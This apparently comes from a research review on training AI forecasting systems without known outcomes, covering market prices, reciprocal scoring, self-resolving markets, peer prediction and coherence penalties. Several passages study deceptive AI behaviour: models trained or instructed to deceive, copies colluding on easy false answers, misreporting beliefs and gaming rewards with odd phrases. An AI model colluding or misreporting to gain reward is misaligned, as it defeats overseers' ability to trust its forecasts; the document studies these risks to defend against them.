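A market price is informative only if people trade on it. Of the 3.29 million Polymarket records that Jia and colleagues collected, 26% showed no trading, although missing data accounts for some of these. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that a Manifold market without bets displays the probability its creator started it with, which is 50% by default. A developer who used that number as a label would not be training the oracle on a crowd forecast.

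Developers can avoid thin markets, as Levy did by choosing the 512 busiest. But traders have good reason to stay away from long-range questions, so choosing busy markets may exclude many of the questions that made prices attractive as labels.

A prediction market's price for a distant event can stay far from the true chance because a bet on 2036 locks up money until 2036. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to $1.48 in ten years, so a dollar bet has to return at least that much on average to be worth making. If an event has a 70% chance, buying Yes and holding it to the end is worthwhile only below 47 cents, and buying No is worthwhile only when the Yes price is above 80 cents. Any Yes price between 47 and 80 cents can therefore persist even if every trader knows that the true chance is 70%. For a question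 that resolves in one year, the range is only 67 to 71 cents.

The distortion is worse for unlikely events. If the true chance is 2%, a trader who bets against the event and holds to the end gains only if the price is above 34%. Many long-range questions are about unlikely events, such as wars and disasters, and an oracle trained on such prices could learn to overestimate the chances of them all. Averaging over more markets wouldn't remove this error, because the markets share it.

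When the wait is shorter, developers can correct for the interest that investors give up by waiting. Suppose a buyer offers $100 a share in cash for a company whose shares traded at $70 before the offer and now trade at $94. The price has risen by $24 of a possible $30, which suggests an 80% chance that the deal will close. But if the payment is six months away, $100 is worth only about $98 today, so the better estimate is $24 out of $28, or 86%. Jajal and colleagues make this kind of adjustment, using each company's guidance on when the deal should close.

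No such formula works for the ten-year market above, because the cost of tying up money leaves a wide range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct, rather than shifting the price by a known amount. A market could fix much of this by paying interest on stakes.

Expert panels and websites that don't use money avoid locking up stakes, but their forecasters also wait years to find out whether they were right. A sponsor could instead pay them immediately for predicting each other's answers, which is the idea behind the third proposal. There is also little evidence on whether experts are good at long-range questions.

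### When the oracle is better than its labellers

Using market prices as labels helps a weak forecaster but can make a strong one less accurate. If the true chance is 0.7, the price is 0.6 and the oracle already answers 0.67, training on the price will pull its answer away from the truth. The best AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on short-term questions, so oracles may soon usually be more accurate than the price on those questions.

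Knowing when to stop using prices as labels is much harder on ten-year questions. To find out whether the oracle has become more accurate than the crowd, a developer would need to score both against outcomes that are not yet available.

The crowd's forecast would still be useful as evidence even if the oracle were more accurate. The system built by Halawi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.179, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.149, but the average of the two forecasts scored 0.146. Adding the system's forecasts slightly improved on the crowd's because the two made different mistakes. A less accurate crowd could improve an oracle's forecasts in the same way.

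A developer can therefore show the oracle the market price and still use the outcome as the label. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) gave a language model the market price and asked it to revise that number in light of the news, which improved its calibration over standard prompts without any training. An oracle trained on outcomes could also learn how much to trust prices, and trust them less as its own forecasts improved. But it would learn this from questions that resolve within months, when prices are most accurate, so it might trust a ten-year price too much.

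## The case for rewarding agreement between forecasters

The third proposal is to reward each forecaster for predicting what other well-informed forecasters will say. This can be used even for questions that never resolve, because it doesn't require an outcome. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, explains why it might work. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point, the choice people make when they want to match each other but can't communicate.

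A developer could pay human experts in this way and train the oracle on their answers, which would improve the expert labels in the second proposal. The developer could also ask several AI models the same question and reward them directly.

The crudest version, called output agreement, pays people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes of this general kind and gives the example of two players who win if they label a picture with the same word. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Paying for agreement can therefore discourage people from using what they know.

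### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more careful version. A sponsor recruits forecasters with good track records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Teammates share evidence and discuss the question, then each submits a forecast. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The sponsor can pay the prizes the same day.

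Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Each number is an equilibrium: if all three choose it, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and the others know that someone in the group does. Then they can win only by answering 500 million, provided that everyone who does the modelling expects it to lead to the same number.

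The scheme relies on forecasters with good records because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, strong forecasters in a tournament with many weak ones will correctly predict the weak forecasters' answer, and everyone will converge on it.

Large teams are meant to solve the lynx problem. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article.

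Reciprocal scoring also lets a sponsor ask directly about cause and effect. A prediction market can forecast how many people will die if a government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't, but governments are more likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is bad. An accurate market could therefore predict more deaths with a mandate even if masks save lives. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can ever observe the answer, but reciprocal scoring doesn't require it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for long-range questions about human extinction for the same reason.

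### Two studies with human forecasters

The first study tested whether people forecast as well under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and excluded those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. Everyone forecast the same ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 deaths in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the real outcomes, and another by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

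| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

These are median errors on a standardized scale, and lower is better. The last column also counts each person's estimates of how high or low the quantity might go. The people who tried to match superforecasters did as well on their best guesses as those who tried to match reality, and slightly but significantly worse on the full range. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

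Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting a separate panel rather than each other. They had good reason to think the panel was more accurate than they were. Karger and colleagues had also offered the panel prizes for matching the real outcomes, so the incentives still depended partly on the truth. The study is good evidence that people will work hard to predict a trustworthy reference, but it doesn't show that two groups with only each other to predict would stay accurate.

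The second study did use two teams, of about a dozen proven forecasters each. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under current policy and under each of 13 alternatives, such as a federal mask mandate. The estimated effect of each alternative was the difference between its death toll and the one under current policy. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

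However, agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. The teams' combined forecast for 2020 under current policy was about 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the count had reached 317,000 by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given a 5% chance to anything above 300,000.

The policy effects can't be checked in this way. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning only large gatherings. The forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, but the forecasters were judging a stricter order than most American states imposed. Astral Codex Ten adds that even a match with the best published study wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters might have found that study and copied its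 results.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, typically because they thought their own team's median, even if wrong, was a good guide to the other team's. They put the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at only 15%, but these forecasters had reputations for accuracy. An AI model trained on the same reward might not share their reluctance to misreport beliefs.

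### Self-resolving markets

The temptation can be strong. Suppose two forecasters both start out giving a policy an even chance of working. Each then privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. If the first forecaster's evidence is favourable, she now puts the policy's chance at 80%. But there is only a 68% chance that the second forecaster's evidence is favourable too, so she expects him to report 80% with probability 0.68 and 20% with probability 0.32. If her prize shrinks with the squared distance from his report, she should report the average of these, about 61%.

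If he reasons the same way, his reports will be closer to 50% than she assumed, so she should move hers closer still. This stops only when both give the same number regardless of what they saw. Karger and colleagues avoid this in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting belief and care at least a little about the truth for its own sake.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid it by letting the second forecaster see the first one's report. If she honestly says 80% and his evidence is also favourable, he will conclude that the chance is about 94%. If his evidence is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he will say 50%. She now expects him to say

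0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%

which is exactly what she believes. This holds in general. Nobody can predict which way a better-informed person's honest forecast will differ from their own, since if they could, they would already have changed their mind. The later forecast can therefore stand in for the truth when scoring the earlier one.

But the first forecaster can now mislead the second. Srinivasan and colleagues give each report its expected log score, treating the final forecast as the true probability. This gives a higher score for agreeing that something is nearly certain than for agreeing that it is a toss-up. In one of their examples, a forecaster who believes the probability is 49% scores −0.693 by saying so. If she says 99% and the next forecaster believes her, she scores −0.055.

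Their solution is to put many other forecasters between her and the one whose report determines her pay. Each one brings new evidence, which gradually washes out the lie. If k later forecasters each have independent evidence, the most that a false report can shift her expectation of the final forecast is

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest probability that any piece of evidence has under either answer, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks under the two answers. With evidence that is right 80% of the time, η is 0.2 and 1 − δ is 0.8, so 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the shift below one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

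The market works as follows. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last k forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else's pay depends on how much closer they brought the market to the final forecast. If the market stood at 50%, a forecaster moved it to 80% and the final forecast was 90%, the payment would be

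0.9 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.33

If the final forecast were 50%, the forecaster would lose 0.22. With k set to 21 and a 1% chance that the market closes after each report, about 100 forecasters would take part on average.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, under five assumptions:

1. The forecasters are rational, care only about their expected pay, and know this about each other.
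2. They share the same starting beliefs.
3. Different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw.
4. Once the true answer is fixed, each forecaster's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
5. Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is overwhelming.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy with AI forecasters, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

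Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test the market, but Lehmann reviews two experiments on similar designs. In one, by Ahlstrom-Vij, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and self-resolving markets, which paid out at their own closing price, were as accurate as normal ones. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference. The other experiment, by Slamka and colleagues, had only 78 participants. It found that self-resolving markets did slightly worse than normal ones, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

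### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related idea directly to AI. Several models answer the same question. One answer is the source, another is the target, and a separate model called the expert tries to predict the target's text. The expert first estimates the target's probability alone, then again after reading the source. The source's score is

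ln P(target | source) − ln P(target)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 1% to 4%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.5%, the source scores −0.69. The models that answer the question take turns as source and target, while the expert only predicts. The expert doesn't have to identify the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

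The method relies on good answers being more useful than bad ones for predicting other answers. A model that solves a hard problem can often show where others will go wrong, but a wrong solution is little help in predicting a right one. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough varied participants and experts.

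In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to repair it without correct answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 on subjects from mathematics to law. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and they trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Simply asking a model to grade the answers worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

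Peer prediction was also more resistant to deception than direct grading. A model that directly graded deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends heavily on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's predictions and to the source's own score.

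The advantage disappeared with larger experts. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores tracked whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
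| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These are correlations, which tend to be low when one of the quantities can only be right or wrong. But the correlations were negative for the two largest experts, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with those experts. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a suitable expert.

The correlation across topics between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. None of the questions was a forecast. Long-range policy questions are probably more like humanities questions than mathematics questions, because people agree less on how to reason about them, so the results only modestly support using peer prediction on an oracle.

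### Agreeing on something false

The main objection to all these schemes is that forecasters can agree on an answer that is easy and false. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is one way to discourage this. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say a policy would raise unemployment, but the group expected only 15% to say so. That answer earns ln(30/15), or 0.69, while the majority's answer loses 0.19. The idea is that people who have seen good evidence for an answer expect others to have seen it too, so they should expect their answer to be more common than the group predicts.

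There is little evidence that the scoring itself works. Lehmann notes that most experiments simply told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining why. Participants became more honest, but this mostly shows they believed the researchers. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the reward it actually receives, so a false assurance about the reward wouldn't help.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues in 2014, which Lehmann also reviews, is more worrying for AI training. Players repeatedly received a private signal and earned money according to how their reports compared with others'. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less honest than players who got a flat fee. The flat fee had an advantage because the game was unusually easy to exploit and honesty took no effort. But reinforcement learning also consists of many repeated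 rounds in which a model learns what earns reward.

Self-resolving markets have a good defence against lazy agreement. If everyone reports the same number, every forecaster after the first earns nothing, because none of them improves on the previous report. But if the forecasters all swapped Yes and No, they would earn exactly as much as they would by reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this too unlikely to worry about, and among strangers it probably is.

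Peer prediction has a similar defence in theory. If every model always gave the same answer, an expert that already predicted that answer would gain nothing from seeing the source's. The experiments, however, used an expert that wasn't updated during training. If all the models began their answers with the same odd phrase, this expert would give the phrase a low probability until it saw the source use it, so the source would earn a reward each time.

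The defence also weakens when many of the models are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, Qiu and colleagues found that a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored better when half the participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. In a test with models from three different families, half of them deceptive, peer prediction could still distinguish the honest models from the deceptive ones. Peer prediction therefore does more than reward the majority answer, but Qiu and colleagues leave the problem of collusion open.

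Near-copies of one model can agree much more easily than two human teams, which need to communicate in order to cheat. A model can predict its copy's answer by working out what it would say itself, even if the copies are kept apart. The reward can also reinforce the wrong behavior when the copies aren't trying to cheat. Suppose we reward each of the earlier model's four attempts at a question (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) for being close to the median of the other three. The 40% and 60% attempts score best whether the true chance is 5% or 95%, so training would make the model more consistent without making it more accurate.

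Using different models helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three forecasters have all read the same favourable article, of a kind that is right 80% of the time. If a later forecaster treats their reports as independent evidence, its estimate rises from 50% to 98%, when it should rise only to 80%. If it knows they all read the same article, the second and third reports add nothing, so they can't correct a mistake in the first. Giving different documents to each copy of a model would reduce the problem, but the copies would still interpret them with the same habits.

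Without some information about the truth, these schemes can't correct a mistake that every forecaster shares, and neither can market prices used as labels. The superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' first study provided this information, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with enough trusted forecasters could put them at the end of the market.

Agreement can still be informative when forecasters are reasonably independent. In work that Lehmann reviews, Atanasov and colleagues tried to identify the best forecasters in two past tournaments by combining accuracy on resolved questions with agreement on open ones. The combination identified skilled forecasters better than accuracy alone, especially early, when few questions had resolved. But in one of the tournaments, the agreement scores barely predicted accuracy.

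A sponsor can also check a few answers at random. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance of applying it, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which report is best. A sponsor could ask an oracle to predict the results of ten experiments and then run only one, as long as the oracle couldn't tell which. This would work for the effects of a drug or a local job scheme, but not for those of a national minimum wage, because the oracle could tell that nobody would ever run that experiment.

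## The case for rewarding coherent probabilities

Suppose an oracle gives a 60% chance that a fusion power station will be selling electricity by the end of 2036. Someone else asks the opposite question, and the oracle gives a 60% chance that no station will be. These probabilities add up to 120%, so we can tell before 2036 that at least one is wrong. A developer could therefore reward the oracle for coherence, meaning how closely its probabilities follow the laws of probability. This reward doesn't require an outcome, a market price or a second forecaster, so the developer can give it immediately on any question, including one that never resolves.

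The laws of probability provide many such checks. The chance of fusion power by 2036 can't exceed the chance by 2040, and all the candidates' chances of winning an election must add up to 100%. Language models often fail these checks, partly because people ask related questions in separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about a stock's return on the next trading day. The answers were incoherent when each question had its own session, but almost perfectly coherent when all 14 were in one prompt. Adding an irrelevant remark to the separate prompts, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could make the incoherence about ten times worse.

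### Measuring incoherence as a sure profit

Suppose an oracle will trade Yes shares like Polymarket's, which pay a dollar if the event happens, at prices set by its probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of trades that makes a profit whatever happens. In the fusion example, a trader can sell the oracle half a share in each answer and collect 60 cents. Exactly one of the two answers will be right, so the trader will pay out 50 cents and keep 10.

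The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that, for a finite set of events, a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that if a developer searches properly and finds no Dutch book, the answers violate none of the laws of probability.

The search starts with a list of possible worlds, which are the combinations of outcomes that logic allows. Let pᵢ be the oracle's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if that event happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't. The trader stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative number for a bet against it. The largest sure profit is

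L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum is the trader's profit in world j. The trader chooses the stakes to maximize the profit in the worst world. Total stakes are limited because otherwise the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet. This problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

With 60% on each side of the fusion question, the best stakes are −½ and −½. If a station is selling electricity by 2036, the profit is

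−½(1 − 0.6) − ½(0 − 0.6) = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1

and it is the same if no station is. So the sure profit is 0.1 per unit staked.

L(p) also measures how far the answers are from coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that it equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make them coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single answer. The two fusion answers add up to 120%, so at least one of them has to move by ten percentage points or more.

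In one example from the study, a model gave 40% to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the next range up, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 78.33%. A trader who bought a third of a share in each part and sold a third of a share in the whole would make 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast a stock's one-day return two, five and ten years ahead. The average sure profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar staked, compared with 0.2 cents for the next trading day. Nobody can score the ten-year forecasts for accuracy until 2035, but their incoherence was measurable immediately.

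Checking a whole set of probabilities for coherence takes much more computation as the number of questions grows. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and nobody knows an efficient way to check large sets in general. Training methods therefore check small groups of closely related questions.

### A better forecast in every world

Coherence also matters for an oracle that never bets. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible world. This holds for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule when the scores for all the events are added together. No such alternative exists for a forecast that is already coherent. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring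 Rules* (Pruss, 2021) notes that later work extended the result to rules that don't add up separate scores.

In the fusion example, one of the two events will happen and the other won't. The summed Brier loss of the 60% and 60% forecast is therefore

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

whichever way the question resolves. Moving both answers to 50% gives 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.50. The oracle gains 0.02 for certain, without learning anything about fusion.

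The reason is geometric. If the first probability is plotted on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The summed Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the real world. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, so moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both worlds. By Pythagoras' theorem, the loss falls by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The same argument works with more events, where the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape with the possible worlds at its corners. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure of distance.

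The gain can be much larger. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 95% chance of winning a tournament but only a 55% chance of reaching the final. Answering 60% and 90% would have a lower summed Brier loss in all three possible worlds:

| What happens | 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins the final | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| The team loses the final | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| The team misses the final | 1.205 | 1.17 |

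The theorem guarantees an improvement in the total but not in each forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the correction reduces the summed squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast goes from exactly right to five points too high.

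### Coherent and wrong

The main weakness of this approach is that every coherent set of probabilities earns the full reward. Suppose the true chance of fusion power by 2036 is 90%:

| Chance given to fusion by 2036 | Chance given to no fusion | Sure profit | Expected summed Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 99% | 0 | 1.76 |

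The last pair is coherent, so a reward for coherence alone ranks it above the first pair and level with the true answer, although its expected loss is more than three times the first pair's. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats 60% and 60% in every world. All the forecasts that do so are within about one percentage point of 50% and 50%. Moving to 50% and 50% reduces the expected loss by 0.02, while knowing the true chance would reduce it by 0.34.

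Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent no matter what anyone asks.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a similar result about an early attempt to train on consistency without labels. The method, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that indicates whether a statement is true. It reads off a probability p⁺ when the answer to a question is "Yes" and p⁻ when the answer is "No", and minimizes

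[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 100%. The second rules out answering 50% to everything. But if p⁺ is always 0 or 1 and p⁻ is its opposite, both terms are zero. A rule that answers Yes to questions with an even number of letters and No to the rest would therefore get a perfect score.

This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many runs learned to detect which word was added instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method learned to predict her opinion. An oracle trained only for coherence could similarly learn to repeat a well-known commentator's forecasts, which may be coherent.

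Coherence is least informative on policy questions. In the minimum wage example, the oracle could coherently give high unemployment a 1% chance if the minimum wage rises and 99% if it doesn't, or the reverse. The laws of probability require only that the overall chance of high unemployment lies between the two. They don't determine which choice is better, which is what the government wanted to know.

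### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a stronger version of the no-profit idea, and the training methods below build on that theory. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has proved or disproved yet, and revises those probabilities over time. The probabilities again act as share prices, with one kind of share for each statement (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*). The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader using an efficient strategy and risking a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

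Avoiding Dutch books is only part of this requirement. Suppose the algorithm keeps giving a 20% chance to a type of statement that is true only 10% of the time. No single price offers a sure profit, but a trader who keeps selling shares in these statements will make more and more money. A logical inductor therefore has to learn the right frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns many patterns of this kind, often long before it could work out the individual answers.

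The traders can enforce accuracy because proofs keep settling some of the statements. An oracle's questions about 2036 won't be settled in time, and those about rejected policies will never be settled. On those questions, traders can punish only incoherence, so a training method needs something else to make the answers accurate.

### Turning coherence into a training signal

Andrews proposes the most direct approach, using L(p) as a penalty. A developer would generate groups of events whose logical relationships are known in advance, such as rain in Boston, rain in New York and rain in both. The model would give a probability for each, and the linear program would calculate the penalty. The developer could word the same question in several ways, so that the penalty also applies when the model's answers change with the phrasing. A second model could search for groups of questions on which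 the first does badly.

Andrews extends the idea to choices, which matters for an oracle that gives policy advice. Suppose an oracle advises a health service with $100 million to spend. At one set of prices it recommends plan A, though plan B would have cost only $90 million. At another set of prices it recommends plan B, though plan A would have cost only $80 million. No consistent set of priorities explains both recommendations. The penalty is the smallest percentage cut in both budgets that would remove the contradiction. Here it is 10%, because with $90 million the first choice no longer shows that the oracle preferred A to a cheaper B. Like the penalty on probabilities, this penalty doesn't depend on whether the priorities are good.

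Andrews did not train any models, and recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other training signals. Lee and colleagues likewise proposed an additional reward without testing it. They suggest asking a forecaster the main question along with related ones, such as whether a presidential candidate will lead the polls in October, and rewarding consistent answers. Some of the related questions would resolve early, so the developer would also have some outcomes to train on.

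Yuan and colleagues did train a model for consistency. For each question, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones, including its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of progressively broader events. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately and explained its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and explanations in the group, about seven on average, and revised the probabilities. Its training loss had three parts with almost equal weights:

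1. The Brier score, on the original questions, whose outcomes were known.
2. A consistency penalty on all the questions. For a pair of opposites this is (p₁ + p₂ − 1)², so 60% and 60% costs 0.04.
3. The squared distance between each revised forecast and GPT-5.1's original.

The added questions had no outcome labels, so only the second and third parts used them. The third part keeps the model from moving these forecasts to arbitrary values just to make them coherent. The explanations help determine which of two conflicting forecasts to change, since one may be based on better evidence. On new questions, the training reduced the three kinds of inconsistency by 83% to 90% and improved accuracy.

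For a ten-year question, however, the third part rewards the model for staying close to GPT-5.1's existing forecast. If GPT-5.1's forecasts about the 2030s are coherent but wrong, neither that part nor the consistency penalty will correct them.

### Training against a trader

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models directly against a trader looking for sure profits. Part of the motivation is that a perfect imitator of human text would still be incoherent. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and 70% of the first group write formally while 70% of the second write informally. A model that imitates them perfectly will give the claim a 70% chance when asked formally and 30% when asked informally. A trader can buy a $1 bet on the claim for 30 cents, sell it for 70 and keep the difference. More data won't fix this,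 because ordinary pretraining never compares the two answers.

The first training experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a loss that combined the model's errors on known facts with the trader's profit. The trader could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. Across four runs, the trader's typical guaranteed profit on negations averaged 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone.

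But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent but inaccurate, and did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. The model either answered 50% to everything, like the 50% and 50% pair in the fusion example, or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts, like the 1% and 99% pair.

A second experiment added a Brier penalty on the statements the trader bet on, wherever their truth was known. Eight of ten runs stayed healthy. The sure profit on negations fell from 0.282 with neither the trader nor the penalty to 0.0015 with both, and the models were as accurate on facts as before. The penalty alone reduced that profit only to 0.118 and did not improve consistency between question formats, so the trader also helped.

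In these experiments the trader knew which bets were valid. Dragonevskiy also tested a small neural network that had to find the valid bets among decoys, and which learned to put about 75% of its stakes on them, up from about half. This matters for an oracle because nobody will have listed all the logical relationships between its answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the original settings still caused one run in four to collapse, but a few more runs with adjusted settings were stable.

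The experiments give good evidence that training can make a model coherent, and they clearly show the danger of doing so without known answers. They used statements of fact, such as which of two rivers is longer, rather than forecasts. A question about 2036 has no known answer yet, so the Brier penalty can't be computed for it. An oracle trained this way would have to learn from questions with known answers not to collapse on questions without them.

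### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a broader notion of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of True or False labels that are both logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

α × Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

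where P is the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ on example xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the labels all seem to express a single idea.

A model could be asked to label four claims as True or False: lying is less harmful than honesty, honesty is less harmful than lying, cheating on software tests is less harmful than writing correct code, and writing correct code is less harmful than cheating. Logical consistency requires one True and one False in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are less harmful, because the model assigns a high probability to one of these labels when given the other.

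The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns it the label that the model predicts is most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score improves. To help it escape a poor start, it also occasionally keeps a label that doesn't improve the score, but less often as the search goes on. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

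The score has two parts. Mutual predictability mostly determines which labels are chosen, but it would also give a high score to labelling everything True. The consistency rule prevents that solution. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the search almost always gave every example the same label on a task comparing chatbot answers, but it rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions.

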